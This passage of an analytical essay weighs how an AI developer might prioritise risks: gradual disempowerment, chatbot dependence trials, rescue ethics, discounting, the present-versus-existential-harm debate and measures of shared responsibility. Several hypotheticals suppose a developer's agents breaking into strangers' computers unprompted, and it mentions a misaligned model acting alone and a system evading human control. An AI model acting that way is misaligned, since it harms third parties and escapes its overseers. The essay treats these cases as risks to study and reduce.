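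The developer also wouldn't know exactly where the line was. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 70. Waiting from the end of year six to the end of year seven then carries an 11% chance of crossing it, an expected loss of about $54 million. Waiting one more year adds 24 percentage points to that chance.

### Whether the path is clear enough to act on

Nobody has figures like these for a whole society, and Kasirzadeh leaves the setting of thresholds to later work. She responds to the objection that her account is too complex and unpredictable to use by arguing that its complexity is an advantage, because it leads people to monitor how harms interact and to look for early signs of instability. This is a good reason to collect data, but a developer would still not know which reading should make it move staff from another risk.

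Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts describe society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, and include only feedback that makes matters worse. But people who feel threatened by a technology organise, go on strike and vote for restrictions, so the trend may slow, split or reverse.

He somewhat overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it. But his objection is important. If people in the model town regained a fifth of their lost contact each year instead of a tenth, the total would level off at 50 and the clubs would never close. Any recovery rate above one-sixth would save them. Kulveit and colleagues in effect predict that society's recovery rate will fall as people lose the money and influence they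 would need to push back, but neither side has measured that rate.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws one version of this path as a flowchart in which more capable AI leads to wide use, wide use pushes people out of paid work, and people without pay cannot afford what they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures including AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how common close relationships with AI systems are. The flowchart also shows that little of the remedy is up to a developer, since much of it consists of managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

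The objection that "gradual disempowerment" is vague is therefore a reason not to put it on a developer's list as a single item. The objection is much weaker for a particular harm from the developer's own product, because the developer can count users, measure changes and alter the design.

### The case for general resilience

Governments could also prepare for slow harms without knowing which of them will do the most damage. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argue for this kind of general resilience. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to spread over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect inequality, loss of trust and similar systemic harms to matter more than an AI takeover. They say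 this contrast roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction, but they think the slow harms are unlikely to be existential.

They also think that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, so they prefer policies that would help in almost any future. These include protecting the free press and fair labour markets, building technical expertise in government, setting up early-warning systems, and requiring companies to report harmful events. They separately list some riskier measures, such as releasing open models, that they expect to help if AI is a normal technology but that could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

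Resilience is a good answer to the objection about vagueness, because it can help against whichever harm turns out to matter. In the model, raising the line from 60 to 70 would keep the clubs open until year twelve, and a faster recovery could keep them open permanently. Resilience suits Kasirzadeh's account, in which the danger is a shock to a weakened society. It is less convincing against gradual disempowerment, because it would have to come from workers, voters and journalists, the same people Kulveit and colleagues expect to lose influence.

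The prediction of slow change is also open to doubt. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, though for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. This finding is too old to show how fast use is growing now. Even if change is slow, a developer could still keep postponing the work, because it would have more reviews at which to do so.

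Most of these policies are for governments to carry out. A developer can report harmful events and give outside researchers data, but it still has to decide how much effort to spend on harms from its own products.

### Evidence on dependence on chatbots

Researchers have begun to measure risk C directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. The team came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, whose product they were testing. They asked participants to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (anything they liked, set personal topics or set impersonal ones).

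Fang and colleagues defined emotional dependence as distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average after the first week was only 1.45. After controlling for time spent, people who used either voice ended the trial slightly less dependent and less lonely than those who used text. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. People spent longer talking to the voices than typing, so these comparisons are slightly less reliable than random assignment would normally make them.

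The best-known result is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and becoming lonelier may have led some of them to talk more. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes such as holidays or the season.

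Other trials have included such a group and found little effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. The SmarterArticles blog post *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment led by the University of British Columbia with nearly 300 new students. Those who texted another student became less lonely, while those who chatted with a supportive bot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

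All these trials gave people a chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away from 625 people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect, and those participants also reported more in-person contact. Their mood and wider well-being did not measurably change.

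The drop in loneliness was larger among people who had held their accounts for longer, whereas daily hours of use made no difference. This is consistent with a harm that accumulates over time, but it is weak evidence because early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. The participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which heavily dependent users might refuse to do, and 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. The study is therefore better evidence that AI replaces everyday contact, such as asking a colleague for help, than that people become attached to AI.

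Studies that follow people for longer have other weaknesses. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, but only 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. The statistical correction for the missing 63% depends on assumptions about who dropped out. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app maker's website, summarises a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness, and loneliness predicted later chatbot use, so a simple correlation between them could reflect either pattern.

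Researchers have not agreed on what they are measuring. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications and found that labels such as "dependence", "attachment" and "problematic use" refer to different processes. Only 22 reported new data, and Yan rated the evidence as weaker in 16 of those and moderate in the other six. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on another review, which concluded that the 12 studies it covered did not establish true attachment or a distinct addiction.

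*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group of "satisfied dependents", who report both less loneliness and more problematic use. A developer that asked only whether its users were happy would count this group as a success and miss the problematic use.

### What short trials can show about years of use

A trial that lasts a few weeks can compare designs. If one voice made people noticeably more dependent within a month, the developer would have good reason to change it. A trial can also find effects that appear quickly, as the deactivation study did. A trial that finds no effect is less informative. In the model of the town, four weeks would add less than 1 unit to a total that becomes dangerous at 60, and a questionnaire could easily miss a change that small.

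A four-week effect can't simply be multiplied by 13 to estimate the effect of a year, because people may grow bored with a chatbot or come to rely on it more. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. This suggests that many people do leave, but it doesn't show whether they went back to the friends they had stopped seeing. Use in trials is also typically low. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged about five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the results are weak evidence about someone who talks to a companion for hours every night.

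Small trials also miss rare harms. If a chatbot caused a severe crisis in one in 10,000 users, a trial with 981 people would have about a 9% chance of including at least one case. A product with 100 million users would have 10,000 such cases.

A developer could learn more by withholding a new feature from a random group of users and following everyone for several years, but it would still have to decide what to do in the meantime. In the town, a five-year study begun at the start of year one would finish at the end of year five, the last date for starting a three-year safeguard. If the study began a year later, its results would come too late. A developer in that position should begin work on the safeguard while the study is running, and can drop it if the harm turns out to be small.

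## Whether imminent harms have a stronger moral claim

Ranking risks by cost of delay gives no extra weight to people already in danger. Many people object that those in danger now should come first, even if the same effort would save more people in future. Philosophers have argued about this mostly with examples from mines and hospitals.

In a case devised by the philosopher Johann Frick, an accident has trapped a miner called Jones, who will die unless someone rescues him. The rescue would use up money that could instead make the mine safer for the 100 other workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, calculates that the safety work would save an expected 100 × 2% = 2 lives. Everybody knows Jones's name, but nobody could name the people saved by the safety work, even afterwards. Although the safety work would avert more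 expected harm, most people would probably want to rescue Jones.

### The rule of rescue

The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in 1986. *The rule of rescue* (2003) explains it as the imperative people feel to save identifiable individuals from an avoidable death. That describes a feeling, but it can be turned into an argument:

- Anyone who can save a person in plain danger of death has a strong duty to do so.
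- The duty holds even if the money would save more people elsewhere.
- People suffering from a harm now are in plain danger, and its future victims are not.
- So present victims come first.

Few people would deny that we have a duty to rescue people in imminent danger. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, gives the example of a lone sailor lost at sea. Calling off the search because the money could do more good elsewhere would seem wrong.

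The claim that cost doesn't matter is harder to defend. Verweij describes enzyme treatments for rare inherited diseases that cost up to €350,000 per patient per year. If a health service has a fixed budget, paying for these treatments means that other patients die. Those patients have families too, but they don't appear on the news. Verweij warns that sympathy is an unfair guide, since people feel more of it for a good-looking mother of two than for an unemployed patient with few friends. He accepts that acting on sympathy may help to sustain it, and that morality would suffer without it. *Public healthcare resource allocation and the Rule of Rescue* also expresses doubt that national policy should exempt one group from opportunity cost at everyone else's expense.

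The feeling may also have little to do with time. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* suggests that people want to help those who face a high risk of dying young. If so, a young person who faces the same risk in ten years will have the same claim to help, and by then it may be too late to help them.

The rule is most convincing when applied to emergencies. If a developer learns that a particular user is about to kill himself, its staff should try to get him help at once, whatever they had planned for that day. The developer can meet this duty by keeping a few people free for emergencies. The duty doesn't imply that the developer should base the rest of its budget on emergencies.

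### Identified and statistical victims

Jones is an identified victim, a particular person known to be in danger. The miners whom the safety work would save are statistical victims, meaning that some of the group will die without it but nobody knows which. Frick's defence of rescuing Jones relies on contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right if the person acting can justify it to everyone affected. People may object only on their own behalf, and many small complaints cannot outweigh one big one. For example, if a doctor can either save Ann from a fatal illness or cure other people's mild headaches, contractualism implies that the doctor should save Ann, however many people have headaches.

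Frick first imagines a rescuer who can either save Jones from certain death or cut Bob's risk of death from 3% to 1%. Jones clearly has the stronger claim. Each of the 100 miners is in Bob's position, and under contractualism their claims can't be added together. No miner's claim is as strong as Jones's, so Jones should be rescued.

This argument compares people's complaints *ex ante*, before anyone knows who will be harmed. If we compare them *ex post*, once the outcome is known, a miner who later dies has just as strong a complaint as Jones. Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally strong complaints, so two such deaths would outweigh one. Frick concludes that an ex post contractualist would abandon Jones. Rüger disagrees, because two is only the average number of deaths from skipping the safety work. The chance of at least two deaths is about 60%, and he thinks an ex post contractualist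 could take that into account.

Both views have awkward results. Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first of two vaccines would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Parents who cared only about their own child would choose the second. The ex post view favours the first, because about 1,000 children would die under the second and each would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Verweij argues that, by the same reasoning, it could be wrong to allow air travel, since crashes will sometimes kill people on the ground who never fly.

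Rüger's objection to the ex ante view involves a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, which are made of heavy glass, flying debris will leave those hostages slightly but permanently disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. You must choose. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism tells you to save her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, the calculation for each hostage is:

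- shoot at the ordinary box: 25/26 × 10 = 9.62
- shoot at the other 25: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52

Once the boxes are opaque, the ex ante view permits letting one hostage die to spare the others a minor injury. Rüger doubts that making the boxes opaque could change what is right, and his doubt seems justified.

*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* defends a preference for identified victims differently, by arguing that people owe justifications only to actual individuals. Jones certainly exists and needs help, but it is uncertain whether anyone will be the victim of a future accident. This argument is weaker when the group at risk is large, because if millions of people use a product, the developer can be practically certain that even a rare harm will have victims. Tomi Francis, who objects to both the ex ante and the ex post views, thinks it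 is sometimes right to protect many people from a small risk of serious harm rather than save a few who would certainly suffer the same harm.

If 1,000 other people worked in the mine, the safety work would save about 20 lives, and Frick also accepts that at some number of expected deaths it would be right to let Jones die. Contractualism alone can't explain this, so he would add other principles, such as concern for the total loss of life. Rüger complains that a theory that can be supplemented whenever it gives the wrong answer isn't worth much. Either way, Frick's defence doesn't support putting a few identified victims ahead of millions of unidentified ones.

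The preference can also depend on when a decision happens to be made. Verweij imagines a health service meeting to set next year's budget for expensive life-saving treatment. People who are already ill count as identified, but those who will fall ill the week after the meeting do not. A developer that plans once a year would similarly favour users whose complaints arrived before its meeting.

More importantly, identified victims are not always the ones who will be harmed soonest. A newborn with a genetic disease that will appear at 40 is an identified victim of a distant harm, while the people whom a cyberattack will hurt next Tuesday are statistical victims of an imminent one. In *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, Frick considers whether treating people who already have AIDS should take priority over preventing a larger number of infections. There, the people needing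 treatment are identified and those who would be infected are statistical. On a developer's list of risks, both groups are usually statistical. Nobody knows whose computers the developer's agents will break into (risk A) or which future users will become dependent on its assistant (risk C), so the argument for favouring identified victims gives neither group priority.

### Discounting later harms

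Economists often give costs and benefits less weight the later they occur. With a discount rate of r a year, a harm of size H that happens in t years counts as

H ÷ (1 + r)^t

If there are good grounds for a positive rate, a harm today matters more than an equal harm later. The usual starting point is the Ramsey formula:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is the rate of pure time preference, or how much less a benefit counts merely because it comes later. If people will be richer in 2050, a dollar will do less good then than it does now. That is a reason to discount future dollars but not future deaths, unless dying is less bad for richer people.

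Uncertainty about future harms does not justify a discount rate, because expected harm already accounts for it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a developer will withdraw a product. The chance that it will still be on sale in ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so any harm it would do in that year should count for only 60% as much. A developer that multiplied by 60% and then applied a discount rate for uncertainty would count the same uncertainty twice. Some harms also become more likely with time, as when a rusting pipe is more likely to burst in its tenth year than in its first. Parfit (1981), in *An attack on the social discount rate*, rejects probability as a ground for discounting, along with opportunity costs, the greater wealth of later generations and people's special ties to those close to them.

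The remaining reason to give imminent harms more weight would be a discount for time itself. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit mentions accidental deaths from escaped radiation as a harm we could impose on our successors. At a pure discount rate of 3% a year, one such death today would count as much as 19 deaths a century from now. It is hard to see what could justify giving those 19 people less weight because they were born later.

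Mogensen writes in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that most moral philosophers think the pure rate of time preference should be zero. He defends a positive rate on the ground that people are permitted to favour some generations over others. This partiality is harder to accept because generations overlap, as *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out. At a 3% rate, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, though all three generations may be alive at once.

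The dispute matters a great deal for climate policy, where effects last for centuries. Even there, Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, calls the use of a discount rate unhelpful and misleading. The dispute matters much less for most decisions about AI. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm five years away counts for 86% of its full size and a harm ten years away for 74%. The second would need to be only about a third larger than a harm today to have the same weight. Estimates of AI risks often differ by a factor of ten, so discounting by a few per cent a year will seldom change which risk comes first.

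### What people know about present harms

A more practical argument for working on present harms is that people understand them better. A developer can check that a present harm exists, look for its cause and see whether a remedy has worked. It can only guess at harms that have not happened yet, so it may spend years on a safeguard against the wrong thing. If effort guided by evidence does more good, present harms should come first.

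Feedback can greatly improve the chance of fixing a problem. Suppose a team has two possible fixes, each with an independent 50% chance of working, and can install only one at a time. If the harm is happening now, the team can try one fix and switch to the other if the harm continues, which gives it a 75% chance of success. If the harm lies years ahead and will happen only once, the team has to choose a fix without first seeing whether it works, so its chance is 50%.

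A developer may have more reason to expect success with present harms, but an estimate of harm averted should already include that, and it doesn't give the victims a stronger moral claim. A large enough future harm can still come first. Suppose one project will certainly avert $1 million of harm this year, and another has a small chance of averting a $1 billion disaster later. The second is better if that chance is above 0.1%. If the developer estimates the chance at between 0.01% and 1%, the second project is worth between $100,000 and $10 million, and the developer doesn't know which project to choose. It may be worth spending a month on narrowing the range. Leaving the disaster off the list would treat the chance as zero, even though the developer has reason to think it is higher.

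Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that people can justify any project if they are free to make up a small probability of an enormous disaster. A developer should therefore ask what evidence supports an estimate, and give less weight to one that would have been the same whatever the evidence.

Present harms aren't always well understood either. Millions of people already talk to chatbots, but researchers still disagree about whether this makes them lonelier.

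### Why the date may not matter

The opposing view is that the date of a harm is no more relevant in itself than the street on which it happens. Pain will be as bad in 2040 as it is today, and the people who feel it then will matter as much as people do now. Future victims also have no way to object, because they don't yet know that they will be victims and some have not been born.

Later harms may affect far more people. Suppose the same effort could protect 10,000 people from an injury this year or 10 million people from the same injury in 2036. Choosing the first group means treating a person harmed in 2036 as worth less than a thousandth of a person harmed now. An existential catastrophe that killed everyone in the next decade would kill about 8 billion people, so reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives in expectation. That figure leaves out everyone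 who would otherwise have been born later. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to exist harms anyone, but the number is very large even without counting those people.

This view can still recommend rescuing Jones if the safety work can wait. Suppose the mine's owners will be able to afford the safety work next year, and the two lives it would save are spread evenly over 20 years. Delaying it by a year would lose about 0.1 lives, so rescuing Jones now and doing the safety work next year would save about 2.9 lives, compared with 2 if the safety work goes first. People who feel strongly that Jones should come first may be assuming that the mine can be made safer later, as it usually can in real life. Frick's example rules this out by making the owners choose one or the other.

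Present harms will often come first because some work on later dangers can wait. When a later danger also needs work now, its being further off is no reason for the developer to neglect it.

### Present harms and future catastrophe in AI

In AI, the debate over the timing of harms has become a debate over which harms get attention. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) reports that the editorial called for serious discussion of "actual risks". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* the same year. According to *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), such critics argue that speculation about future systems draws attention away from demonstrated harms and serves the interests of technology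 companies.

A committee of the UK House of Lords took a milder position and didn't rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material and disinformation.

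Brauner and Chan (2023) helped prepare the May 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they argue that concern about present harms does not compete with concern about possible catastrophes, because the two kinds of harm have the same causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. For example, a healthcare AI system meant to give care to those who needed it most used past spending as a measure of need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the system discriminated against them. Another is that companies and governments rush and rarely have to answer for the results. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to be more efficient, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

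Brauner and Chan propose four remedies that would help with both kinds of harm: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more spending on safety relative to capability. Audits have already uncovered bias in facial recognition and could also reveal a system evading human control.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms to society could make other existential risks worse, an idea close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. If so, work on present harms also reduces the chance of catastrophe, though the paper leaves it to later research to estimate by how much.

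These are good reasons to start with safeguards that help against both. But developers still have to choose, because, as Brauner and Chan acknowledge, the two sometimes require different work. For example, software that stops agents from breaking into other people's computers doesn't help a lonely user who talks to a chatbot all night.

Whether one concern takes resources from the other also depends on how total resources change. Suppose a developer has 20 safety staff, five of whom work on emotional dependence. After a frightening report about catastrophe, it cuts the share working on dependence from 25% to 15%. That work loses two people if the team stays the same size, but gains one if the company also responds to the report by doubling the team. The critics could therefore be right about a company with a fixed budget even if Brauner and Chan are right about society as a whole.

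### Testing the claim of distraction

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this dispute in three survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants from the United States and 1,500 from the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

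Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much impact these would have. Reading about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.18 points. In every group, including the control group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

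One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. A single set of headlines is therefore unlikely to have a big effect on readers, though years of repeated coverage could have a different effect.

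*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". This overstates the finding, because a person answering a survey can give every danger a high rating, while a manager with one free engineer can't assign her full-time to two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the study as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens at the level of institutions to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

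Public concern is also a poor guide to which risk deserves more effort. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners may do well to talk about those subjects, but a message can persuade people because the harm is familiar, even if another harm is larger.

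Researchers would need to track budgets and staff to find out whether talk of catastrophe takes resources from work on present harms. A developer could check its own records to see how many people worked on each risk before and after it began to worry about catastrophe, and whether any new staff were additional or came from other safety work.

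## How much a developer has contributed to a risk

Expected harm doesn't account for when a harm would happen or how much a developer contributed to it. Contribution comes in degrees. Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. One company developed the model, a rival published research that helped to build it, and a security firm noticed the hospital's weak passwords and told nobody. All three had some part in the attack, but few people would call their parts equal.

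### Four kinds of contribution

A developer can contribute to a harm in at least four ways:

- It can cause the harm. Its own agents break into a stranger's computers (risk A).
- It can enable someone else's harmful act. A criminal plans an attack with its model.
- It can fail to prevent the harm. It finds out how criminals are misusing another developer's model (risk B) and warns nobody.
- It can speed up a field that produces the harm. It publishes a cheaper training method, and models that can attack hospitals arrive a year earlier.

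Companies already treat causing harm and enabling it separately. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models, sets out separate safeguards against a "misaligned model" that does harm by itself and a "malicious user" who does harm with the model's help.

Failing to prevent a harm is the most doubtful of the four kinds of contribution. Someone who doesn't throw a rope to a drowning man has not pushed him in. If every such failure counted in full, a developer would have contributed to nearly every harm it could have worked to prevent, and contribution would no longer help it decide which to prioritise. A failure counts for more when the developer had accepted responsibility for preventing the harm, for example by promising to watch for misuse of its own product.

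The harm a developer causes by speeding up the field is hard to measure because it comes through other companies' models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, defends what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and rivals copy them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that this leads others to race too. Both effects could be real, but it is hard to tell which is larger because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

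### Foresight, control and other people's choices

A developer is more responsible for a harm if it could have foreseen it. Similarly, a shop that sells a crowbar to a burglar bears little blame if he looks like any other customer, but much more if he has told the staff which house he means to break into. A developer rarely knows what one user intends, but with millions of users it can be practically sure that some will try to misuse its model. It also learns from each incident, so it has less excuse for the second than for the first. Skipping tests that would have revealed a danger should not reduce its responsibility, because a careful developer would have run them.

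Responsibility also depends on control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. OpenAI's list of safeguards includes refusals that withstand attempts to trick the model, monitoring that catches misuse before it does too much damage, and access limited to people it trusts. A developer that publishes its model's parameters loses most of this control. But it chose to give up that control, so it is still responsible for what it could foresee when it published.

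Most people put the main blame for a crime on the person who freely chose to commit it. If that person used an AI to commit it, their choice reduces the developer's share of responsibility, but by less if the developer expected the crime and could easily have made it harder. A user's choice also reduces the developer's responsibility less when it is less free. For example, a lonely user chooses to open a chatbot every night, but that doesn't excuse the developer much if they designed it to be hard to leave. When the developer's own agents break into a computer that no user told them to attack, no one else's choice reduces the developer's responsibility.

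### Three measures of contribution

If three developers each release a model that would be enough on its own for criminals to shut down hospitals, and an attack follows, the harm is overdetermined. Each developer did enough to cause it, so it would have happened even if one of them had not released its model.

Under the simple counterfactual test, a party's contribution is the harm that would not have happened if it had held back. Suppose three developers each release a model that criminals could use for the same attack. If any one of them had withheld its model, the criminals would have used another, so each developer's contribution is zero by this test, even though the three together made the attack possible.

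Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed a measure that avoids this result. A party's degree of responsibility is

1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the party's act became decisive. Each developer's release becomes decisive once the other two releases are gone, so k is 2 and each developer scores 1/3. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the idea with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for her was decisive and each supporter scores 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each scores 1/6.

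A party's Shapley value is the effect it adds by joining, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. If three developers each release a model that is enough on its own to make an attack possible, the first release makes the attack possible and the other two add nothing. Each developer comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

The two measures give different results if the criminals need two models and all three are available. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each developer 1/2, because one other release would have to be removed before that developer's became decisive. The Shapley value gives each developer 1/3, because whichever developer comes second completes the pair, and each comes second in a third of the possible orders.

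| Three developers release, and the attack needs | Counterfactual test, each | Chockler and Halpern, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one model | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| any two models | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| all three models | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The counterfactual test measures how much harm a developer could avert by holding back alone, so it is useful when the developer is deciding what to do. It is a bad way to assign responsibility afterwards, because it can imply that nobody was responsible or that each of several companies was responsible for the whole harm.

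Chockler and Halpern's measure scores how close a party came to making the difference. Under this measure, a developer doesn't escape all responsibility just because others did the same thing. But the scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can't be used as shares of a bill. Suppose three developers' models were used in an attack that needed only two and cost $90 million. Each developer would score one half, and charging each of them half the cost would raise $135 million.

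Shapley shares always add up to the total, so they suit dividing compensation or the cost of a shared safeguard. They also work when contributions differ in size. Suppose developer X's model alone would lead to $30 million of damage, developer Y's alone to $10 million, and the two together to $60 million, because criminals can combine them. If X is counted first, it adds $30 million and Y adds another $30 million. If Y is counted first, it adds $10 million and X adds $50 million. Each developer's Shapley share is the average of its two figures, which is $40 million for X and $20 million for Y. Under the counterfactual test, X would owe $50 million and Y $30 million, which is $20 million more than the damage. However, calculating Shapley shares requires an estimate of the damage for every combination of parties, and ten developers have 1,024 combinations.

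The shares also depend on who counts as a party. If we add one criminal to the case where any one of three models is enough, the attack needs him and at least one developer. When the four parties are placed in a random order, he completes the set needed for the attack unless he comes first, so his Shapley share is 3/4 and each developer's is 1/12. But if three criminals are ready to attack and only one developer has released a model, the developer's share is 3/4. The formula gives a large share to whoever is hardest to replace, regardless of who meant to do harm.

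None of these scores accounts for what a party knew. Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure for that, the degree of blame, which is the party's expected degree of responsibility given its beliefs. Suppose a developer releases a model believing there is a 50% chance that two rivals will release equivalent models and a 50% chance that neither will. If an attack follows that any one of these models would make possible, the developer's responsibility is 1/3 if both rivals released theirs and 1 if neither did, so its degree of blame is 2/3. A developer that only suspects others will release equivalent models therefore has its blame reduced, but by less than if it were sure.

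People also tend to treat unusual acts as causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that takes into account what is normal. If two of the three developers had tested their models and the third had not, many people would call the untested release the cause of the attack. Unfortunately, if every company stopped testing, no single untested release would stand out as the cause.

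### Small shares in large harms

Many accumulating harms have thousands of contributors, each of whom seems to make no difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with his own victim. Each torturer pressed a button a thousand times, and no single press made the pain noticeably worse. The torturers then changed their method, so that each pressed the button once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffered as much as before, but each torturer could now claim that he had made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

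The claim is a poor excuse. If the effects add up, each torturer is responsible for a thousandth of the pain of each of a thousand people, as much pain as he caused under the old method. Parfit himself argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

Another reply is that a small act may cross a threshold. Suppose an employer cuts its workers' pay by a total of $5 million each time software takes over another 100 tasks. A developer that automates one more task usually triggers no pay cut, but if it has no idea how many tasks have already been automated, it has a 1% chance of automating the hundredth. The expected harm is 1% × $5 million = $50,000, which equals the average harm per task.

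The threshold reply gives the average harm only if the developer is about equally likely to be at any point on the way to the next threshold. In the town whose clubs close at 60 units of lost contact, a developer that knew the total was 10 and falling could be confident that one small change to its chatbot would not close them. If the total was 80, the clubs would already have closed. The developer would still be adding to the loneliness people feel every day, which has no threshold.

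A small share of a large harm can still be a large contribution. Suppose automation costs workers across the economy $50 billion (risk D), the effects add up, and one developer supplied 4% of the tools. Its share of the harm is $2 billion, which could easily exceed the damage from a break-in by its own agents, even though it would be the only developer responsible for the break-in.

### Marginal risk

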